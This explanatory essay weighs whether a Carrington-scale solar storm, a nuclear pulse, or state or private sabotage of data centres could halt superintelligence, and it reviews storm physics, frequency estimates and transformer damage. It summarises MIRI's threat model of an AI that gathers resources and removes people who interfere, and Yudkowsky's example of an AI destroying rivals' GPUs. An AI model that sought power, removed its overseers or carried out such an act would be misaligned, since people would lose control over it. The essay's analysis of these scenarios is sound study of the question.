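# Destroying computing infrastructure to halt advanced AI: what a solar storm or other catastrophe would do, and whether it could be justified

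## The idea and where it came from

Some people who fear that advanced AI will kill everyone have wondered whether a severe solar storm could prevent this by wrecking the computers that companies use to train and run AI systems. "Solar storm" is the everyday name for an eruption on the Sun and its effects at Earth, and extreme ones are usually compared to the Carrington event of September 1859. A few people have also asked whether humans could do similar damage on purpose, and whether anything could justify it.

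The plainest statement of the idea comes from a question on Manifold, a forecasting site where users bet play money on questions that other users write. The question, whose title begins *Will a solar storm at least as powerful as the Carrington Event*, is whether such a storm will reach Earth before anyone creates superintelligence, an AI system that far exceeds humans in nearly every kind of thinking. TheAllMemeingEye, the user who wrote it, describes a "half-baked" thought that a large enough geomagnetic storm (a disturbance of Earth's magnetic field, and the part of a solar storm that threatens power lines) might ruin all our electronics. The user suggests this might be the closest thing we could get to a "pivotal act", the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky's term for a single action that would prevent anyone from building a dangerous superintelligence for a long time.

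The question was already open in May 2024, when a commenter asked whether that week's storm had settled it. Forecasters had just rated that storm G5, the top class on their scale. The author meant a rarer storm, one that matched the 1859 storm in speed, mass and effect on the magnetic field.

Traders put the chance at 30% in late October 2025 and again a month later. That number deserves little trust, because the traders bet play money and the question may not be settled for decades. It also combines two unknowns: how often such storms happen and when superintelligence will arrive. If storms of this size come at random with a yearly chance p, the chance of at least one in T years is 1 − (1 − p)^T. If p were 1%, a round number used only for illustration, a 30% chance would imply that superintelligence is about 35 years away. Someone who expects superintelligence in five years would need p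 to be about 7% to reach the same figure. For any given p, the sooner someone expects superintelligence, the less likely they should think it is that a storm will come first.

Other users quickly found weak points. SaviorofPlant wrote that a geomagnetic storm affects only half the Earth, so at least one of Asia, North America and Europe would keep its chips and power grid. The storm would then cause a considerable delay but would be "not quite the pivotal act you might be hoping for". The claim about half the Earth is doubtful, because a geomagnetic storm disturbs the whole planet's magnetic field and can last long enough for the Earth to make a full rotation. But too many computers might survive even a storm that affected the whole planet. Another user asked whether a storm like that would kill more than a billion people. TheAllMemeingEye, relying on a popular science video, answered that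 deaths could range from a few hundred to billions, depending on how well power grids held up and what happened to farming. That range is too wide to show whether the storm would be much better than the AI catastrophe it was meant to prevent.

### Why anyone would hope for it

The wish makes sense only given a particular belief about superintelligence. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which Yudkowsky co-founded, summarizes that belief in three claims. First, intelligence can go with almost any goal, so a very capable machine won't necessarily be kind. Second, nobody knows how to reliably give such a machine the right goals, which researchers call the alignment problem. Third, whatever its final goal, the machine will probably have reason to gather resources, improve itself and get rid of people who might interfere.

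The longer version is Yudkowsky's *AGI Ruin* (2022), which lists reasons to expect disaster from artificial general intelligence (AGI). Engineers normally learn from failures, but Yudkowsky's central argument is that the first serious failure with a system much smarter than people would kill everybody, leaving nobody to learn from it. He thinks humanity could probably solve the problem with a hundred years and unlimited attempts, but he doesn't think it will get either.

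Many people reject this argument. In the comments under the Manifold question, a user called Snarflak objected that a machine that misunderstood its instructions badly enough to destroy the world would not be superintelligent. This is a fair reply to TheAllMemeingEye's story, in which an AI takes an order to raise profits absurdly literally. It is a weaker reply to MIRI's version, in which the machine may understand what people want and still pursue something else. Even so, much depends on how probable one finds the argument. TheAllMemeingEye put the chance of death from AI at 20 to 40%, but someone who put it at 0.1% would have no reason to welcome a catastrophe as an escape from it.

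Training and running AI systems takes a great deal of processing power, usually called "compute", and more of it tends to make the systems more capable. *The Problem*, another MIRI essay, notes that the width of the birth canal limited the growth of the human brain, whereas giving an AI ten times the computing power is sometimes just a matter of connecting ten times as many GPUs, the specialised chips on which most large AI systems run. MIRI uses this to argue that AI is unlikely to stall at the human level. But if adding chips makes AI more capable, then destroying them ought to limit its capability, and a disaster can destroy chips even though it can't destroy ideas.

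### The pivotal act, and burning all the GPUs

Yudkowsky's term "pivotal act" has a stricter meaning than its use on Manifold suggests. *Pivotal act*, an entry in Arbital, an online reference work on AI alignment, reserves the term for actions that will make a large positive difference a billion years later and warns against stretching it to cover anything that might help a little. Raemon (2022) repeated the warning in *“Pivotal Acts” means something specific*, after the phrase had spread in AI safety discussions during 2020 and 2021, mostly among people who had picked it up from context.

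The Arbital entry explains the distinction with a deck of cards that contains a few aces, which stand for superintelligences. A red ace is a good outcome and a black ace is a disaster. Someone deals cards until an ace turns up. Slowing the dealer by 1% doesn't change the odds of a red ace, because the same aces are still in the deck. An event that changed the aces from 10% red to 90% red would be pivotal.

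A solar storm would, at best, pause AI development for a while. That might count as a pivotal act, since Arbital lists preventing all hostile superintelligences as a potential one, even if the prevention is temporary, as long as the collateral damage is acceptable. But the pause would have to cover every project in the world, and its value would depend on how people used the time. It would help if they spent it learning how to make superintelligence safe, but if they just restored the power supply and rebuilt the same factories, the next superintelligence would be as likely to be hostile as before.

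"Burn all GPUs" is the example Yudkowsky usually gives. (TheAllMemeingEye remembered it as "burn all CPUs", which would destroy far more hardware, because nearly every computer contains these ordinary processors.) *AGI Ruin* describes a scenario in which one developer already has a powerful AI that does what its makers intend. Rivals are perhaps six months or three years behind, and one of them will build a system that kills everyone. The developer must therefore use its AI to do something large enough to stop them all, roughly on the scale of destroying the world's GPUs. Yudkowsky also uses the example to test alignment proposals, asking whether a proposal could make an AI safe even when the AI is powerful enough to do that.

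Yudkowsky offered it as an illustration and said explicitly that he does not advocate it. He calls it a mild overestimate of the power required, and a poor choice even for a developer in that position, because tiny machines would have to hunt down every GPU in a complicated world, and making them do this safely would be needlessly hard. He also says that every pivotal act he knows of is outside what people will discuss politically, and that he chose this example partly so that he could disown it. His disclaimer therefore covers this particular act but not others on the same scale. In *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes*, Andrew Critch recalls criticising the intention to carry out any such act.

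A solar storm is less like Yudkowsky's example of machines that destroy every GPU than it appears on Manifold. Such machines could spare hospitals and could presumably return the following year to destroy replacement GPUs, whereas a storm cannot pick out GPUs and eventually passes. A storm also leaves no one with a safe and powerful AI, which the developer in Yudkowsky's example has from the start. MIRI's edited copy of the essay even replaces "pivotal act" with "pivotal use", meaning the use of an AI.

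Yudkowsky's claim that no weak pivotal acts exist is a further difficulty for anyone who wants to borrow the argument. If a modest step could stop everyone else from building a lethal AI, people could take it now without an AI's help. He says they cannot, because other people of roughly equal power do not want them to succeed. A natural storm avoids this objection only because nobody has to carry it out, so the objection still applies to a deliberate substitute.

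### What AI development rests on

Whether a disaster could stop AI depends on which of the things behind it the disaster would reach. In plain words, they are these:

- AI chips, mostly GPUs, which do the calculations.
- Data centres, the buildings that house the chips and supply them with power, cooling and network connections.
- Electricity, without which the chips are inert.
- Chip factories, which make replacements and the next generation.
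- Model weights, the stored numbers that make up a trained AI system, and which anyone who holds them can copy like any other file.
- Published methods, meaning the papers and computer code that explain how to build such systems.
- Trained people, who know how to do the work and can teach others.

A power failure stops a data centre that has no other supply, but it does not by itself break the chips. Breaking them would set AI back further, and how much further would depend on whether the factories survived to make more. The model weights could survive either kind of damage, because copies can be kept in many buildings on several continents, and researchers would still know the methods.

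In *AGI Ruin*, Yudkowsky argues that humanity cannot simply decide not to build AGI, because GPUs are everywhere and researchers keep improving and publishing their algorithms. Even if every powerful actor held back, he writes, this would only delay AGI unless progress in both hardware and software stopped completely worldwide. He expects that increasingly weak actors will be able to build it with a shrinking share of the world's compute. If he is right, destroying hardware would do only half of what is needed, and it would become less effective as better algorithms reduced the number of chips required.

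### Routes, attitudes and the claims that must hold

The idea of destroying computers to stop AI covers four quite different events, and arguments about one often fail for another. The first is a natural solar storm, which nobody causes. The second is the electromagnetic pulse from a nuclear explosion high above the ground, which people sometimes propose as an artificial solar storm. Third, states could strike data centres with their armed forces or sabotage them, a possibility that Yudkowsky raised in an essay for *TIME* in 2023. Fourth, private individuals or groups could attempt sabotage, with far smaller means and no public authority.

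People can also hope for a disaster and do nothing about it, which is as far as TheAllMemeingEye goes. They can leave society unprotected against one, say by opposing stronger power grids on the grounds that a fragile grid slows AI. Or they can cause one. Nobody can cause a solar storm, so someone waiting for one can only do the first two. People who fear AI need not do any of the three, and some of them try to reduce the harm such disasters would do. The draft paper *AGI safety and losing electricity/industry resilience cost-effectiveness* treats solar storms and nuclear pulses as threats to the long-term future in their own right, and looks for ways to improve the outcome if electricity and industry fail.

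For the idea to work, by whichever route, all of the following have to be true:

1. The event happens in time, before anyone has built a dangerous superintelligence.
2. It destroys computing on a large enough scale, and does not merely interrupt it.
3. The loss lasts, because replacement is slow.
4. The delay makes AI safer when it does come.
5. The cost, in lives above all, is bearable.

The argument is less likely to hold than any one of its claims because it needs all of them to be true. Someone who gave each of the first four claims a 50% chance, assuming the earlier ones were true, would give all four together a chance of about 6%. That estimate does not yet account for any deaths.

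The fourth claim needs scrutiny because a delay would directly ease only one of the two difficulties Yudkowsky describes. These are a deadline and the need to succeed on the first critical try, and he thinks either would be extremely hard on its own. A delay eases the deadline, but it helps with the first try only if people use the extra years to prepare, and people who have just lost their computers and electricity might not be well placed to do that.

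It would also be hard to destroy enough computing to halt advanced AI while keeping the harm to people bearable. An attack on one building might harm few people, but it would leave nearly all the world's compute running. A catastrophe that damaged chips on every continent would very probably damage water supplies and hospitals too.

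## How large solar storms get, how often they come, and why none can be ordered

Whether a big enough solar storm would come in time depends on how large storms get and how often they happen. Popular accounts tend to conflate three things that leave the Sun at different speeds and do different kinds of harm.

### Light, particles and plasma

A solar flare is a burst of light and X-rays that reaches Earth in about eight minutes. Watching for one gives no warning, because no signal can arrive before the light does. The X-rays disturb the layer of the upper atmosphere that long-distance radio depends on, but only on the side of Earth facing the Sun. The Sun can also emit bursts of radio noise, which Cliver, Schrijver and colleagues (2022), in *Extreme solar events*, describe as a threat to radar and radio communications.

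Energetic particles, mostly protons, arrive next. On 11 November 2025, a flare's X-rays peaked at 10:04 universal time, and ground detectors registered the first particles by 10:14, according to *Continued activity of the 25th cycle* (2026). These particles can harm satellites and flip bits in computer memory. They also raise the radiation dose for astronauts and for passengers on polar flights, as Strickland (2026) explained in *Sun releases the largest solar radiation storm ‘in over 20 years’*.

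The coronal mass ejection (CME), a cloud of magnetised plasma (electrically charged gas), is the slowest part of a solar storm to reach Earth. One that left the Sun on 18 January 2026 arrived the next day. The fastest that Cliver and colleagues list took 14.6 hours, in August 1972, and others take several days. CMEs cause the largest geomagnetic storms, so they matter most to anyone hoping a solar storm will cut off the power.

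A big flare doesn't guarantee a big storm. Physicists usually compare storms by the Dst index, an hourly measure of how much the Earth's magnetic field has weakened at four observatories at fairly low latitudes. The index is in nanoteslas (nT), and a more negative number means a stronger storm. The Earth's own field at the equator is about 30,000 nT. In October 2024 a group of sunspots produced two flares in the top class, X7.1 and X9.0, and several CMEs, but the storm that followed reached only about −148 nT. *A Major Geomagnetic Storm in 2024 October Linked to Sympathetic CME--Prominence Eruptions* (2026) describes how a single CME led to a storm of −333 nT a few days later, when the Sun was less active.

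### Why the direction of the field matters

Near the equator, the Earth's magnetic field points north. If the field inside an arriving CME points south, the two fields connect and energy flows from the CME into the space around the Earth. If the CME's field points north, most of that energy goes past.

The best example is the record-breaking CME of August 1972, which caused little disruption. In *Geomagnetic Storms* (2015), a risk review for the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, David Roodman attributes this to the CME's magnetic field pointing north. Cliver and colleagues cite an estimate that the same CME with a southward field would have produced a storm of about −1,400 nT, probably worse than the storm of 1859.

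Forecasters can see a CME leave the Sun, so they often know a day or more ahead that one is coming. In January 2026 they had time to telephone airlines, NASA and the body that oversees the reliability of North America's grid. But a storm's strength depends partly on which way the cloud's magnetic field points, and forecasters can't be sure of that until the cloud reaches spacecraft about 1.5 million km from Earth on the sunward side. The cloud covers the remaining distance in a little over 12 minutes at 2,000 km/s, or about 36 minutes at 700 km/s. A stream of solar wind at roughly the lower speed barely disturbed the Earth's field in November 2026 because it had little sustained southward field of its own, according to The Watchers' *Northern lights are possible at high latitudes on November 17 and 18* (2026).

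### The largest storms on record

The Dst record begins in 1957, so all earlier values are reconstructions. On 1 September 1859 the English astronomer Richard Carrington saw a flare, and a great storm began less than a day later. It sent the magnetometers at Greenwich and Kew off their scales. The most useful readings come from an observatory in Bombay, where staff were still taking them by hand. Estimates of the storm's Dst range from −625 to −1,760 nT, though recent ones tend to be near −950 nT.

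The values below for 1859, 1921 and 1989 come from Cliver and colleagues. They suggest about −1,000 nT for 1872, while *The Extreme Space Weather Event of 1872 February* (2025) gives a more cautious estimate of −834 nT. Roodman reports the range for 2012, and the last two values come from *A Pileup of Coronal Mass Ejections Produced the Largest Geomagnetic Storm* (2024) and *Multi-instrument constraints on a hemispherically asymmetric positive ionospheric storm* (2026).

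| Storm | Lowest Dst (nT) |
|---|---|
| September 1859 | −949 ± 30 |
| February 1872 | −834 to about −1,000 |
| May 1921 | −907 ± 132 |
| March 1989 | −589 |
| July 2012 (missed Earth) | −480 to −1,182, had it hit |
| May 2024 | −412 |
| November 2025 | −214 |

The storms of 1872 and 1921 were about as strong as the 1859 storm. The 1989 storm, which blacked out Quebec, was well over half as strong, and the May 2024 storm was less than half as strong, even though forecasters put it in their top class. Rankings depend on the index. By SYM-H, a similar measure with finer time steps, the May 2024 storm was the second strongest of the space age, according to *Interplanetary Causes and Impacts of the 2024 May Superstorm on the Geosphere* (2024).

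The July 2012 CME missed the Earth because it left from the far side of the Sun. It swept over a NASA spacecraft, which gave physicists unusually good measurements. It reached the distance of the Earth's orbit in under 19 hours, helped by a slower CME that had cleared its path four days before. Since the Sun turns once in less than a month, the same eruption a couple of weeks earlier or later could have hit us. It is less clear that a hit would have been a disaster. Roodman quotes simulations by the team that studied the CME, which suggest that ground-level electric fields might have been comparable to those in the 1989 and 2003 storms, or slightly larger.

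Estimates differ on whether a storm could be far worse than any of these. Theoretical limits in Cliver and colleagues' review run from about −2,000 to −2,500 nT. *A limit for the values of the Dst geomagnetic index* (2024) puts the limit at only about −851 nT, by fitting a curve to data from 1957 to 2014. The reconstructed value for 1859 is beyond that, so this limit looks too low.

John Kappenman, an analyst of the threat to power grids, has argued that a once-in-a-century storm could be ten times as strong as the one in 1989. Roodman traced the number to David Stenquist, a Swedish telegraph engineer whose copper lines melted in May 1921. The melting implied at least 6.3 volts per kilometre in the ground, while the survival of his iron lines ruled out 20. Stenquist settled on about 10, but later authors repeated the 20 he had rejected as if it were a measurement. Kappenman also compared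 this peak at one place with a value for the whole Quebec region, even though the magnetic field at the worst spot in 1989, in Denmark, changed about four times as fast as Quebec's. After correcting both problems, Roodman found that the 1921 storm may have been no worse on this measure than those of the 1980s. He concludes that no storm in the last two centuries was more than about twice as strong as the largest recent ones.

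### The older events in tree rings

Tree rings preserve signs of much larger events. When energetic particles strike the atmosphere, they produce carbon-14, which trees absorb as they grow. Two Japanese cedars show a carbon-14 jump of about 12% between 774 and 775, and researchers have found similar events in 993–994 and around 660 BC. Roodman called their origin disputed in 2015, but Cliver and colleagues, writing later, think the evidence for a solar cause is strong.

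The eruption of 774 may have caused a record geomagnetic storm, but the carbon-14 in tree rings can't establish that one many times larger than 1859's struck. Carbon-14 records the particles that reached the Earth, not whether the CME hit or which way its magnetic field pointed. A large particle storm can come with a less exceptional geomagnetic storm. January 2026 brought the largest radiation storm in more than 20 years, yet the geomagnetic storm that came with it was only "severe", a class below that of May 2024.

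### Would a storm affect only half the Earth?

A geomagnetic storm affects the whole planet because it strengthens the ring current, a flow of charged particles that circles Earth high above the equator. In September 1859, the sharpest drop in the magnetic field at Bombay coincided with intense aurora over North and South America, and instruments in Rome and Yekaterinburg recorded strong disturbances around the same time. SaviorofPlant's claim on Manifold would be right about the X-rays from a flare, which reach only the sunlit side of Earth, but it is wrong about geomagnetic storms.

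Even a storm that reaches the whole globe is more severe in some places than in others. The danger to power lines comes from rapid changes in the magnetic field, which are usually greatest at high latitudes and can be very local. Roodman describes a map of the August 1972 storm, drawn from 14 stations in North America, that shows the field changing by 2,200 nT per minute over Alberta. A minute later, that peak had split into two of about 700 nT per minute. Many places might therefore escape the worst, but which ones would depend on latitude, local geology and luck, and they wouldn't all lie on one side of the globe. A low latitude doesn't guarantee safety either. Cliver and colleagues point out that in the three greatest storms, the aurora and its electric currents came unusually close to the equator.

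### How often they come

Riley's *On the probability of occurrence of extreme space weather events* (2012) gives the best-known estimate, about a 12% chance of another Carrington event in any decade. It counts any storm beyond −850 nT and assumes that storms follow a power law. Under a power law, if storms twice as strong are ten times rarer, then storms four times as strong are a hundred times rarer, and so on without limit. This relationship forms a straight line on a graph with logarithmic scales, and Riley extended that line from recorded storms to one the size of the 1859 storm.

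Roodman's main objection, in *The risk of geomagnetic storms to the grid* (2015), is that the line isn't straight. On each of Riley's graphs the most extreme events fall below it, which suggests that very large storms are rarer than the line predicts. Roodman tried a generalised Pareto distribution instead, a family of curves that can bend downwards and that statisticians recommend for the extreme end of almost any data set. Using Dst records from 1957 to 2014, he found that a power law gave a 17.6% chance per decade of a storm beyond −850 nT. The bending curve gave 0.33%, with a 95% confidence interval from 0 to 4.0%. (Later in the same review he gives 0.27% with an interval up to 8.6%, and says it would be responsible to emphasise the high end.)

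He also found problems with two of Riley's four data sets. One used nitrate in polar ice as a record of solar particles, but later research showed that nitrate doesn't record them. The other used the speeds of CMEs as they left the Sun, but many fast CMEs miss the Earth or arrive with a northward magnetic field.

Riley and Love (2017), in *Extreme geomagnetic storms*, fitted two curves to the record of past storms. A power law gave a 10.3% chance of an extreme storm per decade, with a 95% interval from 0.9 to 18.7%. A lognormal distribution, which falls off faster for the largest storms, gave 3.0%, with an interval from 0.6 to 9.0%. The choice of curve changes the estimate more than threefold, and the intervals overlap so much that the data can hardly show which curve is better.

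I'd expect most readers to side with Roodman at this point, but his central figure is hard to square with the older storms.

Three storms of about this size have struck in the roughly 167 years since 1859. If the true chance were 0.33% per decade, the odds of seeing three or more in that time would be about 1 in 37,000. At 8.6%, the top of Roodman's wider interval, they would be about 1 in 5. Roodman warned that his data began a century after the Carrington storm and might understate the risk. Cliver and colleagues make a similar point about another low estimate, in which a −845 nT storm is a once-in-a-thousand-years event, although the Earth seems to have had three that large in about 160 years.

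Counting past storms may overstate how often they come, because the count starts in 1859, the year of an extreme storm. If no storms that large occurred between 1800 and 1859, starting in 1800 would lower the rate from one every 56 years to one every 75. The values for the 1859 and 1872 storms also each depend on a single observatory.

Some of the disagreement is only about definitions. Yermolaev, Lodkina and colleagues (2012), in *Occurrence rate of extreme magnetic storms*, expect a Carrington storm about once in 500 years, but they define it as a storm of −1,760 nT. *Extreme Value Analysis of Solar Flare Events* (2018) estimates that a flare as strong as Carrington's occurs once in 110 years, but such a flare might not cause a great storm. For storms beyond −850 nT, the studies that Cliver and colleagues collected give average waits of 49 to 333 years, with a median of 93.

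### The odds before superintelligence

If storms come at random, once in 150 years on average, the chance of at least one within five years is 1 − exp(−5/150), or about 3%. The table gives the results of the same calculation for the other estimates. Its last column shows how long it would take for the chance to reach Manifold's 30%.

| Assumed rate | Within 5 years | Within 10 years | Years until 30% |
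|---|---|---|---|
| 0.33% a decade (Roodman's central figure) | 0.2% | 0.3% | about 1,080 |
| 3.0% a decade (Riley and Love, lognormal) | 1.5% | 3.0% | 117 |
| One in 150 years | 3.3% | 6.4% | 54 |
| 12% a decade (Riley) | 6.2% | 12% | 28 |
| Three in 167 years | 8.6% | 16% | 20 |

These figures assume a constant rate, but CMEs are more common near the peak of the Sun's 11-year cycle. Even so, the cycle is a poor guide to the largest storms. Both the 1859 storm and the 2012 near miss came during fairly weak cycles.

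Even on Riley's estimate, the market's 30% would fit a trader who expects superintelligence in about 28 years. It would also fit a trader who thinks there is a 75% chance that superintelligence arrives in five years and a 25% chance that it never does. If it never does, a great storm will eventually come first. At 12% a decade, this trader's answer is 0.75 × 6.2% + 25%, or about 30%. About 25 of those 30 percentage points come from cases where there is no superintelligence for a storm to stop. In the cases where superintelligence is coming, the trader gives the storm only a 6% chance of arriving first.

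Among people who hope for a solar storm because they fear AI, those who expect superintelligence soon have the strongest reason to hope. But on any of these estimates, the chance of a Carrington-sized storm within five years is less than one in ten.

### Why nobody can cause one

A large solar flare releases about 10^25 joules. That is about fifty million times the energy of the largest nuclear bomb ever exploded, a Soviet test in 1961 that released about 2 × 10^17 joules. Cliver and colleagues estimate that the Carrington flare released about 5 × 10^25 joules as light, and that the flare and its CME together released about 2 × 10^26 joules, nearly a billion times the energy of the bomb.

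There is no known way for a disturbance as small as a bomb to set off a large sunspot group. Comparing their energies doesn't settle this by itself, because the Sun already stores the energy in twisted magnetic fields, and a skier can start an avalanche without supplying the energy of the falling snow. But the sunspot group behind Carrington's flare covered roughly 6 billion square kilometres, about twelve times the surface of the Earth, and the Sun gives off more energy in a billionth of a second than the largest bomb released.

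Even if someone could set off an eruption, it would have to happen near the middle of the Sun's disc as seen from Earth, and the CME would have to arrive with its magnetic field pointing south. Forecasters can't reliably predict that direction a day ahead, and no one can control it.

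## From a magnetic storm to a power cut

A geomagnetic storm acts on long conductors such as power lines, pipelines and railways, so it would affect a data centre mainly through the grid that supplies its electricity. A storm like the one in 1859 might cause a blackout lasting a few hours or many months. The length depends mostly on whether the storm ruins or only interrupts transformers, the large machines that raise and lower the voltage at the ends of long power lines.

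### How the current gets into the grid

An arriving CME strengthens the electrojets, electric currents high in the atmosphere that typically carry millions of amperes, according to NERC's *2012 Special Reliability Assessment Interim Report*. (NERC, the North American Electric Reliability Corporation, writes and enforces the reliability rules for the continent's grid.) As the electrojets grow, shrink and move, they change the magnetic field at the ground, and a changing magnetic field induces an electric field. Physicists call the electric field along the Earth's surface the geoelectric field and measure it in volts per kilometre.

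The strength of the electric field depends on how fast the magnetic field changes and on the rock below. Physicists calculate it one frequency at a time as E = ZB/μ₀, where B is the size of the magnetic variation at that frequency, μ₀ is a constant, and Z is the impedance of the ground, which survey teams have measured at sites across the United States. Rock that conducts electricity poorly has a high impedance, so the same storm produces a stronger electric field over old igneous rock than over the sediments of a coastal plain. *A State-Level Assessment of Space Weather Impact on the Virginia Power Grid* (Verma, Bor and colleagues, 2026) cites a survey of the north-eastern United States in which the sites with the highest and lowest estimated once-in-a-century fields were both in Virginia.

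For safety, engineers connect the transformers at the ends of most high-voltage lines to the ground, and this completes a loop. The geoelectric field can drive a current up from the ground through one transformer, along the line, and down into the ground through another. This is the geomagnetically induced current, or GIC. If a uniform field E points along a line of length L, the voltage is E × L, and

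GIC = E × L / R,

where R is the resistance of the whole loop. In a real storm the field varies along the route, so modellers add up its effect piece by piece. A stretch of line at right angles to the field adds nothing.

A GIC usually takes between ten seconds and nearly three hours to complete one cycle, whereas the grid's own current completes 50 or 60 cycles every second. A GIC is therefore practically a direct current, which these transformers are not designed to carry.

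### A worked example

A field of 2 volts per kilometre pointing straight along a 200 km line produces 400 volts. That is tiny compared with the hundreds of thousands of volts on the line, but the line's resistance is also very low. Power lines carry their current in three conductors, called phases. If each phase has a resistance of 0.02 ohms per kilometre, or 4 ohms over the whole line, and the transformers and ground connections add 1 ohm, the GIC is 400 / 5 = 80 amperes in each phase. These are round numbers chosen for illustration, not values from a real line.

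US rules require a grid company to assess how hot a transformer would get in a standard test storm if the storm would drive a GIC of 75 amperes or more per phase through it. The current in this example is just over that threshold. NERC set the threshold to identify transformers that need a closer look, and many may well tolerate more current.

Lengthening the line adds resistance as well as voltage, so the current rises less than in proportion to the length. The same field would drive 89 amperes through a 400 km line, and it could not drive more than 100 amperes through a line of this kind, however long. Doubling the field, however, doubles the current.

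Fields much stronger than 2 volts per kilometre are possible. Oughton, Bor and colleagues (2024), in *Major Space Weather Risks Identified via Coupled Physics-Engineering-Economic Modeling*, estimate that the storm of May 2024 produced isolated peaks near 12 volts per kilometre in the United States, and that a storm expected once in 250 years would produce peaks of about 32. Multiplying such a peak by the length of a whole line would overstate the voltage, because the strongest fields are local and few lines run in the same direction as the field. The paper's highest estimate for any line is about 1,100 volts, which a field of 32 volts per kilometre would produce in only 34 km.

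### What happens inside a transformer

A GIC of 80 amperes is small compared with the current a busy transmission line normally carries, but it causes trouble because it doesn't alternate.

A transformer has coils of wire around a steel core. Alternating current in one coil magnetises the core in one direction and then the other, and this changing magnetism produces a current in the other coil. Designers size the core for this normal range, with a limited margin. A GIC adds steady magnetisation in one direction. During the half of each cycle when the normal magnetisation points the same way, the core reaches the most magnetism it can hold, which engineers call half-cycle saturation.

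The magnetic field then spreads beyond the core and heats the windings and the steel parts around them. If the heating is strong and lasts long enough, it damages the insulation. Saturation also makes the transformer draw current in sharp pulses instead of a smooth wave. These pulses contain harmonics, currents at multiples of the grid's normal frequency, which can set off automatic switches (relays) that should operate only during a fault.

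A saturated transformer also uses far more reactive power, which flows back and forth to maintain the electric and magnetic fields in the grid's equipment. Reactive power does no useful work, but the voltage falls if there is too little of it. Grid companies supply it partly with banks of capacitors, devices that store electric charge. A storm can saturate many transformers at once, and their harmonics can make relays disconnect the capacitor banks just as demand for reactive power jumps.

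### Voltage collapse and transformer damage

If the voltage falls too far, a whole region can lose power within seconds or minutes. This is voltage collapse, and NERC considers it the most likely result of a severe storm. Most of the equipment survives, so NERC expects operators to restore power in hours or days.

Damaged transformers take far longer to repair. Lloyd's (2013), the London insurance market, estimated that repairing or replacing large transformers takes weeks to months. In 2014, the US Department of Energy reported waits of 5 to 16 months for a new one, and longer when demand is high. But losing one does not necessarily cause a blackout, because a grid has other routes for the power. NERC writes that even the loss of a few of the largest transformers would rarely threaten the system. A long blackout would require many failures, or a few in places with no good alternative supply.

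The blackout in Quebec on 13 March 1989 was a voltage collapse. Relays disconnected equipment supplying reactive power, which NERC names as a primary cause. The grid went down in about 90 seconds, and more than six million people lost power. Hydro-Québec, the provincial power company, had restored most of the power after about nine hours. Oughton and colleagues cite an estimate of $6.5 million for the damaged equipment and $13.2 million for all the repairs.

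Two large transformers in Quebec were damaged. Roodman attributes this to the grid's collapse rather than to GIC heating, because voltage surged when a hydroelectric complex suddenly disconnected from the rest of the grid. The Salem nuclear plant in New Jersey provides better evidence that the storm damaged equipment directly. A transformer there failed after the same storm, and NERC traces the failure to strong currents that the storm set circulating in its low-voltage windings.

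Grids got through the next great storms with less disruption. In autumn 2003 a storm cut power to a large area around Malmö in southern Sweden, an outage that lasted several hours according to Europhysics News. *A worst-case solar storm could knock out satellites, GPS and power grids* lists both Sweden and South Africa as having widespread outages in October 2003, but Roodman describes a study of eight South African transformers that began to deteriorate right after the storms and failed months later. This finding is more worrying because South Africa is far from the latitudes where engineers expect the worst GICs.

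The magnetic storm of May 2024 caused no widespread grid failure in the United States, according to Chip.pl's *Burza słoneczna może zniszczyć naszą gospodarkę. Eksperci oszacowali potencjalne straty* (2026). However, farmers in at least 12 states had problems with GPS, and one estimate puts the loss to US agriculture at $500 million. The lack of widespread grid failure is only partly reassuring, because the 2024 storm was less than half as strong as the one in 1859.

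### Would a storm destroy hundreds of transformers?

The alarming forecasts come mostly from the analyst John Kappenman, who set out a worst case for the US grid in a 2010 report for the consultancy Metatech. The figures usually quoted for it are more than 300 large transformers lost and 130 million people without power, in some versions for years.

A blackout that long is conceivable because manufacturers build these machines to order and grid companies keep few spares. A US buyer normally waits 5 to 12 months for one made domestically, or 6 to 16 months for an import. Roodman warns that if hundreds failed together, the factories could have a backlog of years. Any factories in the blacked-out region would also be short of power.

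The US Department of Homeland Security asked JASON, a group of scientists who advise the US government, whether this was plausible. JASON answered "We are not convinced" in *Impacts of Severe Space Weather on the Electric Grid* (2011). It objected that Kappenman's analysis relied on proprietary algorithms, which other experts could not check, and called the analysis unsuitable as a basis for national policy. JASON still thought severe damage was possible, because US companies had done little to protect their equipment, and it noted that nobody had done a rigorous risk assessment. According to the Federation of American Scientists, the department then refused to make the study public.

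The following year, a NERC task force examined how transformers heat up and how the grid behaves, and found no support for the claim that a severe storm would destroy large numbers of transformers. It expected damage mainly to older transformers of certain designs and to those near the end of their working lives.

NERC's view deserves some caution, because its task force drew heavily on the industry. Roodman points out that power companies and equipment makers strongly influence grid regulation in many countries, and that pride and self-interest give them reasons to play the problem down. Kappenman's side has its own interests. Storm Analysis Consultants, the firm he represented when he briefed JASON, later produced graphs that Roodman found intriguing. They suggest that geomagnetic storms are the main cause of transformer failures in the United States, and that engineers miss this because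 the failures come so long after the storms.

If this is right, storms do more harm than power companies recognise. But slow failures would be easier to cope with, because companies could replace the transformers one at a time instead of running out of spares in a week. A hundred transformers failing over two years would therefore be much less likely to stop AI than a hundred failing in one night.

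Roodman doubts the worst case mainly because recent storms destroyed a handful of transformers at most. He infers from the historical record that a future storm could be at most about twice as strong, and he finds it hard to imagine that such a storm would destroy hundreds. He allows that damage could grow much faster beyond certain thresholds. Nobody has tested this properly, because a test would require putting larger currents through large transformers than any storm has so far.

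### What the newer models estimate

Oughton and colleagues published their model in *AGU Advances* in 2026. Most of its data and code are open, unlike those of Kappenman's model. They used measurements of the ground to convert magnetic records of 92 storms into geoelectric fields. They then fitted a curve to the strongest fields at each site and extended it to estimate the fields in storms expected once in 100 or 250 years. Finally, they applied these fields to a map of more than 10,000 substations (the sites where transformers stand) and more than 16,000 lines to calculate the GICs.

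The exact transformer types are not public, so the modellers drew them at random thousands of times and calculated the chance of failure at each substation. They assigned every home and business to the nearest substation. Finally, they used an input-output model, a table of how much each industry buys from the others, to estimate losses at firms that kept their power but lost suppliers or customers.

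Researchers estimate that a 100-year storm would cut power to 3.5 million people and 91,000 businesses, at a cost of $1.22 billion a day, according to Eos, the news magazine of the American Geophysical Union. A 250-year storm would cut power to about 5.1 million people and 135,000 businesses and cost $1.81 billion a day, with a 95% confidence interval of $1.65 to $1.96 billion. Their model does not include how long the outages would last.

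In the model, about 1.5% of Americans lose power in the 250-year storm. This is far below Kappenman's worst case, but the model counts only transformers that overheat. It leaves out voltage collapse, so it would miss the blackout that voltage collapse caused in Quebec. It also leaves out cascades, in which one failure overloads other equipment and causes further failures. Oughton and colleagues therefore describe their estimates as generally a lower bound.

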